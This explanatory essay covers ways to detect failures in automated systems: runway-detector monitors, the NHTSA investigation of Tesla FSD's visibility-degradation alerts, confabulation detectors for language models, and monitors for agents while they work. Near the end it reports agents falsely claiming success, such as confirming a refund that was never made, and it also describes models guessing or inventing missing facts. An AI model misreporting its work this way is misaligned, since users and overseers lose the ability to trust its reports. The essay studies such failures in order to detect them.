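In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2023) compared confidence scores from research on uncertainty, OOD detection and methods that train a network to predict its own errors. Each field had its own tests and often left out the others' methods. When the team tested how well all the scores detected a classifier's failures across several kinds of shift, the plain softmax score did best overall.

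Softmax probably does well because many errors are confusions between two known classes, which it measures directly. An energy detector can miss these confusions. For example, logits of 10, 0 and 0 give a top softmax probability of almost 1, while logits of 9.3, 9.3 and 0 give 0.5. The energy is about −10.0 in both cases, so an energy detector would treat them alike.

A baseline detector can be hard to beat and still be too weak to trigger a handover. Newer evaluations have mostly confirmed this with more demanding tests. Li and colleagues used unfamiliar images that resembled familiar ones, and Lehmann and colleagues used simulated cloud. The runway experiment also measured the effect of rejecting correct answers in a particular safety-critical task, which neither team did.

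### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues trained YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They kept five other runways for validation, because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-duplicates in both the training and validation sets. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 further runways. They counted an error on an image if the network missed the runway, drew a box that overlapped too little with the true one, or marked something else as a runway.

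By the paper's count, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, which may be slightly low. The network found 78.1% of the runways, and each image has one runway, so it was wrong on at least 21.9% of the images. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison between monitors much.

The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside the landing cone. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and amount of edge detail, and rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training set. Both could run before the network did. The third monitor used the network's internal features. The team had recorded the last-layer values for correct detections, grouped them and drawn a box around each group. The monitor could then reject a detection whose values fell outside every box.

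The last two columns below follow from the paper's figures.

| Monitors | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 12.7% | 27.5% | 34.9% | 19.5% |
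| ODD and internal features | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| OOD and internal features | 13.1% | 20.2% | 27.3% | 18.0% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors cut the residual hazard almost in half, from 20.2% to 10.5%, but they also rejected 31.1% of all images even though the network had got them right. Most of the reduction came from using fewer images. Rejecting the same share of images at random, 40.8%, would have cut the residual hazard to about 12.0%. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted.

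Nearly all of the advantage over random rejection came from the monitor that used internal features. Alone, it rejected about one image in ten, and the error rate on the accepted images was 18.1%. Adding the other two quadrupled the rejections but barely changed the error rate.

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement one another, because the combined gain of 9.7 points is close to the 12.7-point sum of the separate gains. However, the gains would add up in much the same way if the three monitors rejected images independently and at random, at the same rates. The near-additivity shows that the monitors tend to reject different images, but it is weak evidence that each finds its own kind of error.

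In the ODD monitor's defence, designers never meant the network to work outside the landing cone, so rejecting a correct answer there is arguably no loss. The team deliberately chose a simple OOD monitor to illustrate the principle. It also seems to have fitted the training runways too closely. The paper gives 1% as an example of the cut-off. Applied at each end of four properties, that cut-off would reject at most about 8% of images like the training set, but the monitor rejected 19% of the test images. Some of those lay outside the landing cone, which may account for part of the difference.

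### Fog, blur and noise

The team then altered the test images with five kinds of corruption at three strengths each. The ODD monitor could not react to these, and the other two behaved very differently from each other. The table gives the share that each rejected of the images the model got wrong and of those it got right, calculated from the paper's results for some of the corruptions.

| Corruption | Network wrong | OOD monitor: wrong images rejected | OOD monitor: right images rejected | Feature monitor: wrong images rejected | Feature monitor: right images rejected |
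|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

Under heavy noise, the OOD monitor left no residual hazard because it rejected every image. In heavy fog, it rejected about 95% of the images, at almost the same rate whether the network got them right or wrong. The monitor detects bad conditions, but it can't pick out the network's errors within a given condition.

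That could still be useful if the monitor reacted most strongly to the conditions that harm the network most. It did for heavy noise, but it rejected only about a fifth of the images with medium frosted blur, which harmed the network more than heavy fog did. The fog evidently moves the four measured properties further from normal than this blur does, even though it harms the network less.

The internal-feature monitor was the best of the three on clean images, but under heavy noise it rejected nearly half of the images the network got right and hardly any of those it got wrong. One likely reason is that it examines the values behind each detection, so if the network misses the runway, there may be nothing to examine and no alarm. Dario and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that a monitor tied to the network's internal workings is affected by the same disturbances as the network.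 They recommend filtering out plainly abnormal images first, then using the feature monitor for the finer decisions.

They consider a high rejection rate acceptable on abnormal images because these are rare in practice. How rare they are depends on where the aircraft flies, and an airline that often lands in mist might encounter them regularly. Their conclusion from the clean images, that availability with current monitors is insufficient for deployment in safety-critical systems, is harder to dispute. The experiment used one small network, a strict standard of accuracy and separate images, so it doesn't show the best that any monitor could do. A real approach would supply a stream of images, and a better network would make fewer errors, though with fewer errors to catch, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

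### Tesla's degradation detection system

Tesla has already put a comparable trigger on the road. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system drives the car while the human driver supervises. In mid-2021 the company began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. At the same time it developed a degradation detection system, meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver. Tesla sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

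Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that the company switched off radar because vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. His argument concerns how well the car perceives the road in general. Switching off radar also removed a sensor that glare and fog affect much less than they affect cameras, and which could have been used to check the cameras. The degradation detector presumably has to judge the cameras from their own images.

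In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into whether FSD could detect sun glare, fog or airborne dust and respond appropriately. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four cars had crashed with FSD engaged after entering areas with these conditions, and one of them struck and killed a pedestrian.

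By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, including the one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage, has a narrower focus than the 2024 document: whether the system detects that camera visibility has degraded and warns the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings where the alert was late or absent. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

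A late alert may not help the driver at all. At 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour), an alert one second before impact leaves the driver 30 metres in which to look up, understand the situation and brake.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. The timing suggests that the report prompted the work, but NHTSA does not claim this. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

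In that estimate, affecting a crash could mean preventing it or only giving an earlier alert. Three out of nine also isn't the new detector's overall success rate, because the nine crashes are all cases in which the old detector failed or warned too late. The new detector might do much better in ordinary fog, or it might lack some ability that the old one had, and neither would show up in these nine crashes.

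On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. The opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), adds six recent incidents that may be related. It extends the agency's concern to the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated". NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

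### Allegation, finding and Tesla's position

NHTSA has made specific statements about the crashes it reviewed, such as when the alerts came, but it says only that the data raise concerns about the system in general. It has not determined that the cars have a safety defect, and its July 2026 letter to Tesla calls the failure to detect and warn the "Alleged Defect". Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, however, reports as a finding that the detector fails to warn drivers when road conditions blind the cameras. The article says NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027, and then either closes the case or presses for a recall.

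Outsiders will find it hard to judge Tesla's detailed answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for one entire response, so no public version exists. Transport Topics reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg News when the agency upgraded the case.

Parts of Tesla's position are public. NHTSA acknowledges that Tesla's manuals and earlier communications require an attentive driver at all times, so in Tesla's view the driver is always the fallback, with or without an alert. Tesla also told investors in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If this works, the detector would be needed less often in glare, but that would not show that it recognises fog or dust. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

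Some of Tesla's public statements fit poorly with the manuals. NHTSA's July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks Tesla whether its post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" is accurate, and whether Musk's post claiming that it "can operate in all conditions" is. A driver who believed these claims would have little reason to watch more closely as visibility fell, and so would depend more on the alert.

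To answer the letter's technical questions, Tesla has to give the time from when an obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it, and from then until the system decides whether to stay engaged. It must also give the time from first detection to any alert, and from the alert to disengagement. These intervals add up to a delay, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres for every two seconds lost at any stage. Tesla must also say which conditions the system can't recognise at all.

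NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led the system to miss more real cases. It refers to a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A softer alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to overlook it, so they could miss the warning even when the detector recognises fog in time.

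Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on individual crashes, photon-counting and false alarms. The deadline for the question about the intervals remained 12 August. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis.

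### Why nine crashes give no miss rate

The detector's miss rate is the share of episodes of degraded vision in which it fails to give a timely alert. Crash files contain only the episodes that ended in a reported crash. They omit cases where a car drives through fog without an alert but has nothing in its way, and cases where the driver takes over after a timely alert and avoids a crash.

If one in 100 missed episodes ended in a crash, and a timely alert always prevented a crash, two very different detectors would each result in nine crashes.

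| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes of degraded vision | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Missed episodes | 900 | 900 |
| Crashes | 9 | 9 |
| Miss rate | 90% | 0.09% |

In this example, a crash is recorded only if the detector has failed, so in both cases the alert failed in every recorded crash. The absence of alerts in the nine Tesla crashes therefore can't show whether misses are common or rare.

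Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is about one per 356,000, but that rate doesn't measure the detector's reliability, because it also depends on how many owners use FSD, how often they meet glare or fog, and how often they brake in time without an alert. Tesla also described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Owner complaints don't reveal any missed crashes, since NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists none for this case.

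The files show that the failure happens, that ordinary glare or dust can be enough to cause it, and that an alert can come too late to help. This is strong evidence for a regulator deciding whether to investigate, but an engineer setting a threshold also needs the episodes that are not in the files.

In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each month in each driving mode since July 2024. With those figures, the agency could calculate crashes per mile under FSD, but not the detector's miss rate, because the mileage figures don't separate clear air from fog. NHTSA also asked how many correct alarms, false alarms and misses the detector had in Tesla's own tests. Those counts would give a miss rate for the examples Tesla chose. The rate on the road could be much higher if the examples contain little low sun, or if the people who labelled them overlooked faint dust.

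Measuring directly how often the detector misses poor visibility would require a random sample of drives and an independent record of visibility, such as data from a second kind of sensor or reviews of the video by people. If the detector gave a timely alert in all of 299 randomly chosen episodes of poor visibility, engineers could claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them. The claim would cover only the roads, seasons and software version in the sample, so it might not hold after a software update, which Tesla can issue overnight.

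## How can confabulation by a language model be flagged?

When a language model invents a court case, the case reads just like a real one. It gives no physical clue, such as the glare on a lens that Tesla's detector can look for.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define confabulations as fluent claims that are wrong and arbitrary. Arbitrary means that the answer changes with irrelevant details, such as the random seed. A model asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, may answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D (wrong) on the next. "Hallucination", the more common word, also covers falsehoods that a model learned from its training text and repeats every time. Arbitrary answers are easier to detect than these repeated falsehoods because a program can measure how much the answers vary.

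### One fact, many wordings

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This can serve as a measure of confidence, but it falls as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer 0.12, even if both state the same fact. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities mostly corrects for this.

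Wording is a bigger problem. Suppose a model always answers that the capital of France is Paris, but is equally likely to write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris". Another model is equally likely to write "Paris", "Lyon" or "Marseille". Each answer has a probability of one third in both cases, so the entropy, a measure of spread, is the same. A trigger based on these probabilities would treat the two models alike, even though only the first gives answers that agree with each other.

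### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues measure the spread over meanings instead of wordings, in three steps. They first sample several answers to the same question, usually ten. A second language model then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. Finally, the method adds up the probability of each group and computes the entropy over groups:

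semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

In a simpler version, *p* is the share of the samples in each group. If ten answers about sotorasib fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the values of *p* are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This version performed about as well, and it works even if the developer doesn't reveal token probabilities.

| Meaning | Samples | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
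| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Some other protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be 2.30, the maximum, if all ten answers had different meanings, and 0 (because ln 1 = 0) if they all named KRAS G12D, even though all ten would be false.

The score applies to the question as a whole, so it is 0.90 whether the user sees the correct protein or the wrong one. An alarm here would therefore sometimes withhold a correct answer. Ten samples can also miss variation, because if a model gives a different answer one time in ten, all ten samples will still agree about 35% of the time.

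The method can also group answers incorrectly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" on some runs and "1 October 1998" on others. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

A paragraph makes many claims, and a model may just mention them in a different order each time. For biographies written by GPT-4, the team therefore split each text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. A claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. This method takes many model calls per paragraph.

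Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2 and Falcon, are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing the methods.

### Scores inflated by answer length

Later work cast doubt on many other published results. To test a detector, researchers have to label each answer as right or wrong, and many did this with ROUGE, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual ROUGE cut-off for a right answer, whether or not they were right. A detector that mainly responds to length will therefore seem to detect errors.

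The team tested several detectors on two small models and relabelled the answers with GPT-4o-mini, whose labels agreed much better with human raters than the original ones did. In the worst case, the AUROC of a score based on token probabilities fell from 0.852 to 0.584 under the new labels. This is a 31% drop, though the paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. Semantic entropy was the least affected. Its average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 on one model and stayed at about 0.76 on the other.

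The average length of the sampled answers was also a fair detector of confabulation. With example answers in the prompt, it scored 0.72 and 0.71 on the two models, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Length is partly a real signal, since wrong answers tended to be longer. But a designer can't rely on it where good answers are also long, as in a medical consultation.

### Asking the model

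The signal that takes the least compute is the model's own stated confidence, such as "I am 90% sure", which adds only a few tokens. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which stated confidence performed poorly or did not carry over to new kinds of question, and also cites evidence that further training improves it.

Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version called P(True), in which the model receives a list of its own sampled answers, then the main answer, and chooses between "True" and "False". The score is the probability it gives to "True". The average AUROC was 0.698, well below that of semantic entropy, even though the prompt included up to 20 worked examples with the correct verdicts. P(True) improved with model size, so it may be more competitive on current models. It doesn't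 take much less compute than semantic entropy, because it also requires sampling several answers.

### Checking against sources

A system can instead split an answer into claims, search for evidence on each one, and have a model check the claim against it. This is slow because a single sentence can expand into tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and model calls (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*).

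They measured the accuracy of such a check because they needed labels for their own experiments. They planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages and had Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, look for them. It found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the details they had left unchanged. At those rates, if one detail in ten were false, almost two thirds of the flags would be false alarms. Later models may do better. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) had models judge answers about his own life and reports that the best ones identified known errors with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.93, though a single biography is a narrow test.

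Checking a model's claim against a source works best if the source is independent of the model, such as a land registry. A web page is less independent, because the model may have learned a falsehood from that very page.

### Probes on internal activations

Obeso and colleagues used their web-search labels to train a much faster detector. As a model writes, the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the token belongs to an invented name, date, citation or similar detail. The probe adds almost no computation and can flag an error while the model is still writing. For a stronger version, they also trained small additions to the network, called adapters.

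The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B on two sets of long answers (LongFact and the medical HealthBench), short trivia answers, and mathematics. "Caught" is the share of errors detected when the threshold allows 10% false alarms.

| Test | Semantic entropy: AUROC | Caught | Linear probe: AUROC | Caught | Probe with adapters: AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 39% | 0.87 | 65% | 0.90 | 72% |
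| HealthBench | 0.60 | 26% | 0.87 | 65% | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 55% | 0.95 | 86% | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH | 0.79 | 40% | 0.86 | 69% | 0.88 | 65% |

Probes clearly beat semantic entropy, especially on long text. But with a false-alarm rate of 10% per detail, an answer with 20 correct details would set off at least one false alarm 88% of the time, if false alarms were independent. Imperfect labels also limit how well a probe can learn and how accurately anyone can measure its performance.

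Obeso and colleagues also tried using the probe to make the model abstain. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the model attempted about 80% of questions without the probe and got under 30% of those right. With the probe, the system stopped generating and abstained as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Meaningfully reducing errors also meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for real use. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that non-linear probes detect errors better than linear ones.

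A learned detector can also be unreliable on inputs unlike its training data. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations to predict wrong answers, and it performed worse when the training and test questions came from different datasets. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no labelled examples. Obeso's probes transferred better, working on HealthBench and MATH even though neither was in their training data. But on long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. An engineer who tuned a probe on trivia, where labels are easy to get, would overestimate how well it worked on legal advice.

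The probes are also limited because they look for invented details. If a model writes that one scientist supervised another when they never met, there may be no single false detail to flag, because both scientists are real.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confabulation to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out ones it hasn't seen. The researchers prove that, for such facts, a well-calibrated model's error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

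The reasoning relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays the model has to produce will belong to people it has never read about. For each of these people, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then imitate the text poorly.

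Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with errors in it.

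They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points for answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, which doesn't match its own formula.) This is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 1 − *t*. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), calls tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations, and suggests adapting existing benchmarks in this way.

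Rewarding a language model for abstaining can't improve its signal that an answer lacks grounding. If that signal is weak, the trained model will still answer some questions it should decline and decline some it could have answered. According to *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a language model has no mechanism for detecting a lack of grounding at all, so rewarding abstention can only teach it when abstaining usually appears in text. That claim is too strong, because semantic entropy and probes both extract a usable signal from the model itself.

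*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a change in incentives by rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Human ratings are another incentive to change, besides benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training on their preferences can also reward invention.

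Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the Kalai paper, says hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain. The two claims are compatible if the proof concerns models that must match the true answer every time. For a trigger, the practical issue is how many correct answers a system loses by abstaining often enough to avoid hallucinating.

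### Questions that should not get an answer

*I-CALM* (2026) separates questions that have a verifiable answer the model doesn't know from questions that have no good answer, however much the model knows. An example of the second kind is a user asking how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. Semantic entropy will be high if the model assumes a different weight each time it answers, but zero if it always assumes 20 kilograms.

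Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to test whether models decline questions they should not answer. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 such questions, including ones with missing information, false premises or no known answer. Another language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. Across 20 models, abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on a medical set with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones in the same family.

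Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even on mathematics problems from which the team had deleted necessary information, although the reasoning models were better at solving intact problems. One of them often made up the missing facts. Letting it reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

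The researchers suspect that the training reward is the cause, because it favors definite answers. Two pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025 are limited evidence about reasoning models in general. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Instructions that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

A monitor might flag confabulation better if it read the reasoning as well as the answer. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, though counting these as abstentions also produced more false alarms. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain.

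### Newer models

More recent results vary widely between models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a false-premise test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented species of microbe but could answer "NA" for species they didn't know. Models classified between 0.5% (GPT-5 nano) and 92% (a small Llama model) of the invented species anyway, and the full GPT-5 classified 2.5%. The best models can evidently handle this kind of false premise when the prompt allows them to answer "NA". However, a model that answered "NA" to everything would also have scored perfectly on the invented names.

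The website Live in the Future lists results for three 2026 models on a factual benchmark called AA-Omniscience. All three had an accuracy of about 57%, but their hallucination rates were 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of all the questions. The hallucination rate is probably the share of the remaining 43% that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining. On that reading, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on about 15%. The site is a secondary source, and its figures need checking against the benchmark itself. If the figures are right, models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how often they abstain.

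### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model makes every time. They argue that confabulations must be a large share of errors, because semantic entropy, which targets only confabulations, beat methods that could in principle catch every kind of error.

The AUROC of 0.79 is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the errors were confabulations. Suppose a detector scored every confabulation above every right answer but couldn't tell repeated errors from right answers. If 58% of errors were confabulations, its AUROC would be 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79. A detector that was equally mediocre on every kind of error could have the same AUROC. With the first detector, a designer could remove all the confabulations without rejecting any right answers, but couldn't remove the other 42% of errors without rejecting right answers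 at the same rate.

The share of errors that a model repeats when resampled may also be growing. Li and Hai estimated that repeated votes from one model are almost perfectly correlated, but their tasks asked models to accept or reject items, so the estimate may not apply to open questions. If it does, resampling a recent model will reveal few of its mistakes. A second model may share the misconception. A probe might detect a repeated error if it was trained on similar errors, but the training labels have to come from outside the model, for example from a search or a human expert.

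## How can an agent's failure be flagged while it is still working?

A detector can check a chatbot's finished answer before the user reads it, because an error such as an invented court case does no harm until someone relies on it. An agent acts while it works, and may have deleted files, moved money or cancelled a flight before it writes its closing message. An alarm raised then is too late to prevent those actions.

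Errors also compound. If an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right and never recovers from a mistake, it will complete 61% of 50-step tasks and 13% of 200-step tasks. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, but an early mistake can also make later ones more likely.

False alarms add up in the same way. A monitor that flags 1% of good steps would interrupt 39% of flawless 50-step runs, so the designer has to limit false alarms per run instead of per step. Measuring the monitor's delay is harder than for a flight computer, because someone has to mark where each failed run first went wrong.

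### Asking a coding agent about its chances

One simple monitor is a second agent, built on the same model, that estimates the first agent's chance of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across four files. The monitoring agent made its estimate before the work began, at three points during it, or after reading the finished patch (the proposed code change). It could read the code but not run the tests.

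The table gives the average estimate, followed in brackets by the AUROC for telling successes from failures.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
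| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Finished patch, asked to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models greatly overestimated the chance that their finished patches were correct. Their estimates fell during the work, but by similar amounts whether or not the task succeeded, so the drop was a poor warning of failure. Claude's estimates fell slightly further on successful tasks. A trigger that stopped Claude whenever its estimate dropped below 30% would probably have stopped most runs by the three-quarter point, whether or not they were going to succeed.

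Estimates of success made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished patch, even though the reviewer had more information. The researchers suggest that a plausible patch raises the reviewer's estimate and leads it to give less weight to the task's difficulty. With only 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

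Asking the reviewer to look for bugs made its estimates more realistic, at about twice the cost. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of being right to a one-line fix that failed. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still drop the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

For Gemini and Claude, the request lowered the estimates more on bad patches than on good ones, though neither difference was statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates about equally on both. That improves calibration but doesn't help a trigger, because lowering every estimate by the same amount has the same effect as moving the threshold.

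### Research agents that change direction

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked uncertainty through much longer runs. Five openly available models answered difficult research questions by searching the web, using up to 80 tool calls, and stated their confidence at every step. The researchers also calculated several measures from the models' token probabilities.

At the last step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure averaged more than 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Combining the measures didn't help.

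| Alarm if confidence is below 80% | Failed runs caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 62% | 68% |
| At the end | 46% | 95% |

About 62% of runs failed, so alarms raised at random would have been right almost as often as the halfway alarm. A deployed monitor would also have to estimate when a run was halfway, since nobody knows a run's length until it ends.

The researchers attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, and found the right man only after combining the clues. Its early confidence of 65% to 70% applied to searches it soon dropped. On one set of questions, agents explicitly changed direction at least once in 87% of runs,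 and the average was 8.5 changes per run.

Before the last change of direction, confidence barely correlated with the result (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because later steps are also closer to the end, when the agent has seen more evidence.

Mid-run confidence was more useful on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, where its AUROC at the halfway point was 0.66 to 0.78 across three models. Li, Yu and colleagues point out that commands change files and settings, so an agent can't switch to a new approach as freely as it can start a new search. Kaddour and colleagues got much weaker halfway results on coding (0.51 to 0.64), but they used different models and a separate observer. The mix of tasks may also matter, because if some are very easy and others nearly impossible, a monitor can score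 well just by telling them apart.

The team also compared two ways to use the signal. One paused the agent to reflect whenever its confidence dropped during a run, and the other let it finish and restarted the task if its final confidence was low. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models tested and on all three question sets. Restarting suits web research because reading pages changes nothing, but it can't undo an action such as cancelling a flight.

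### False claims of success

An agent may also report that it has finished a task when it hasn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and gives the example of an airline agent that confirms a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. The benchmark compared the final state of the database with the correct one.

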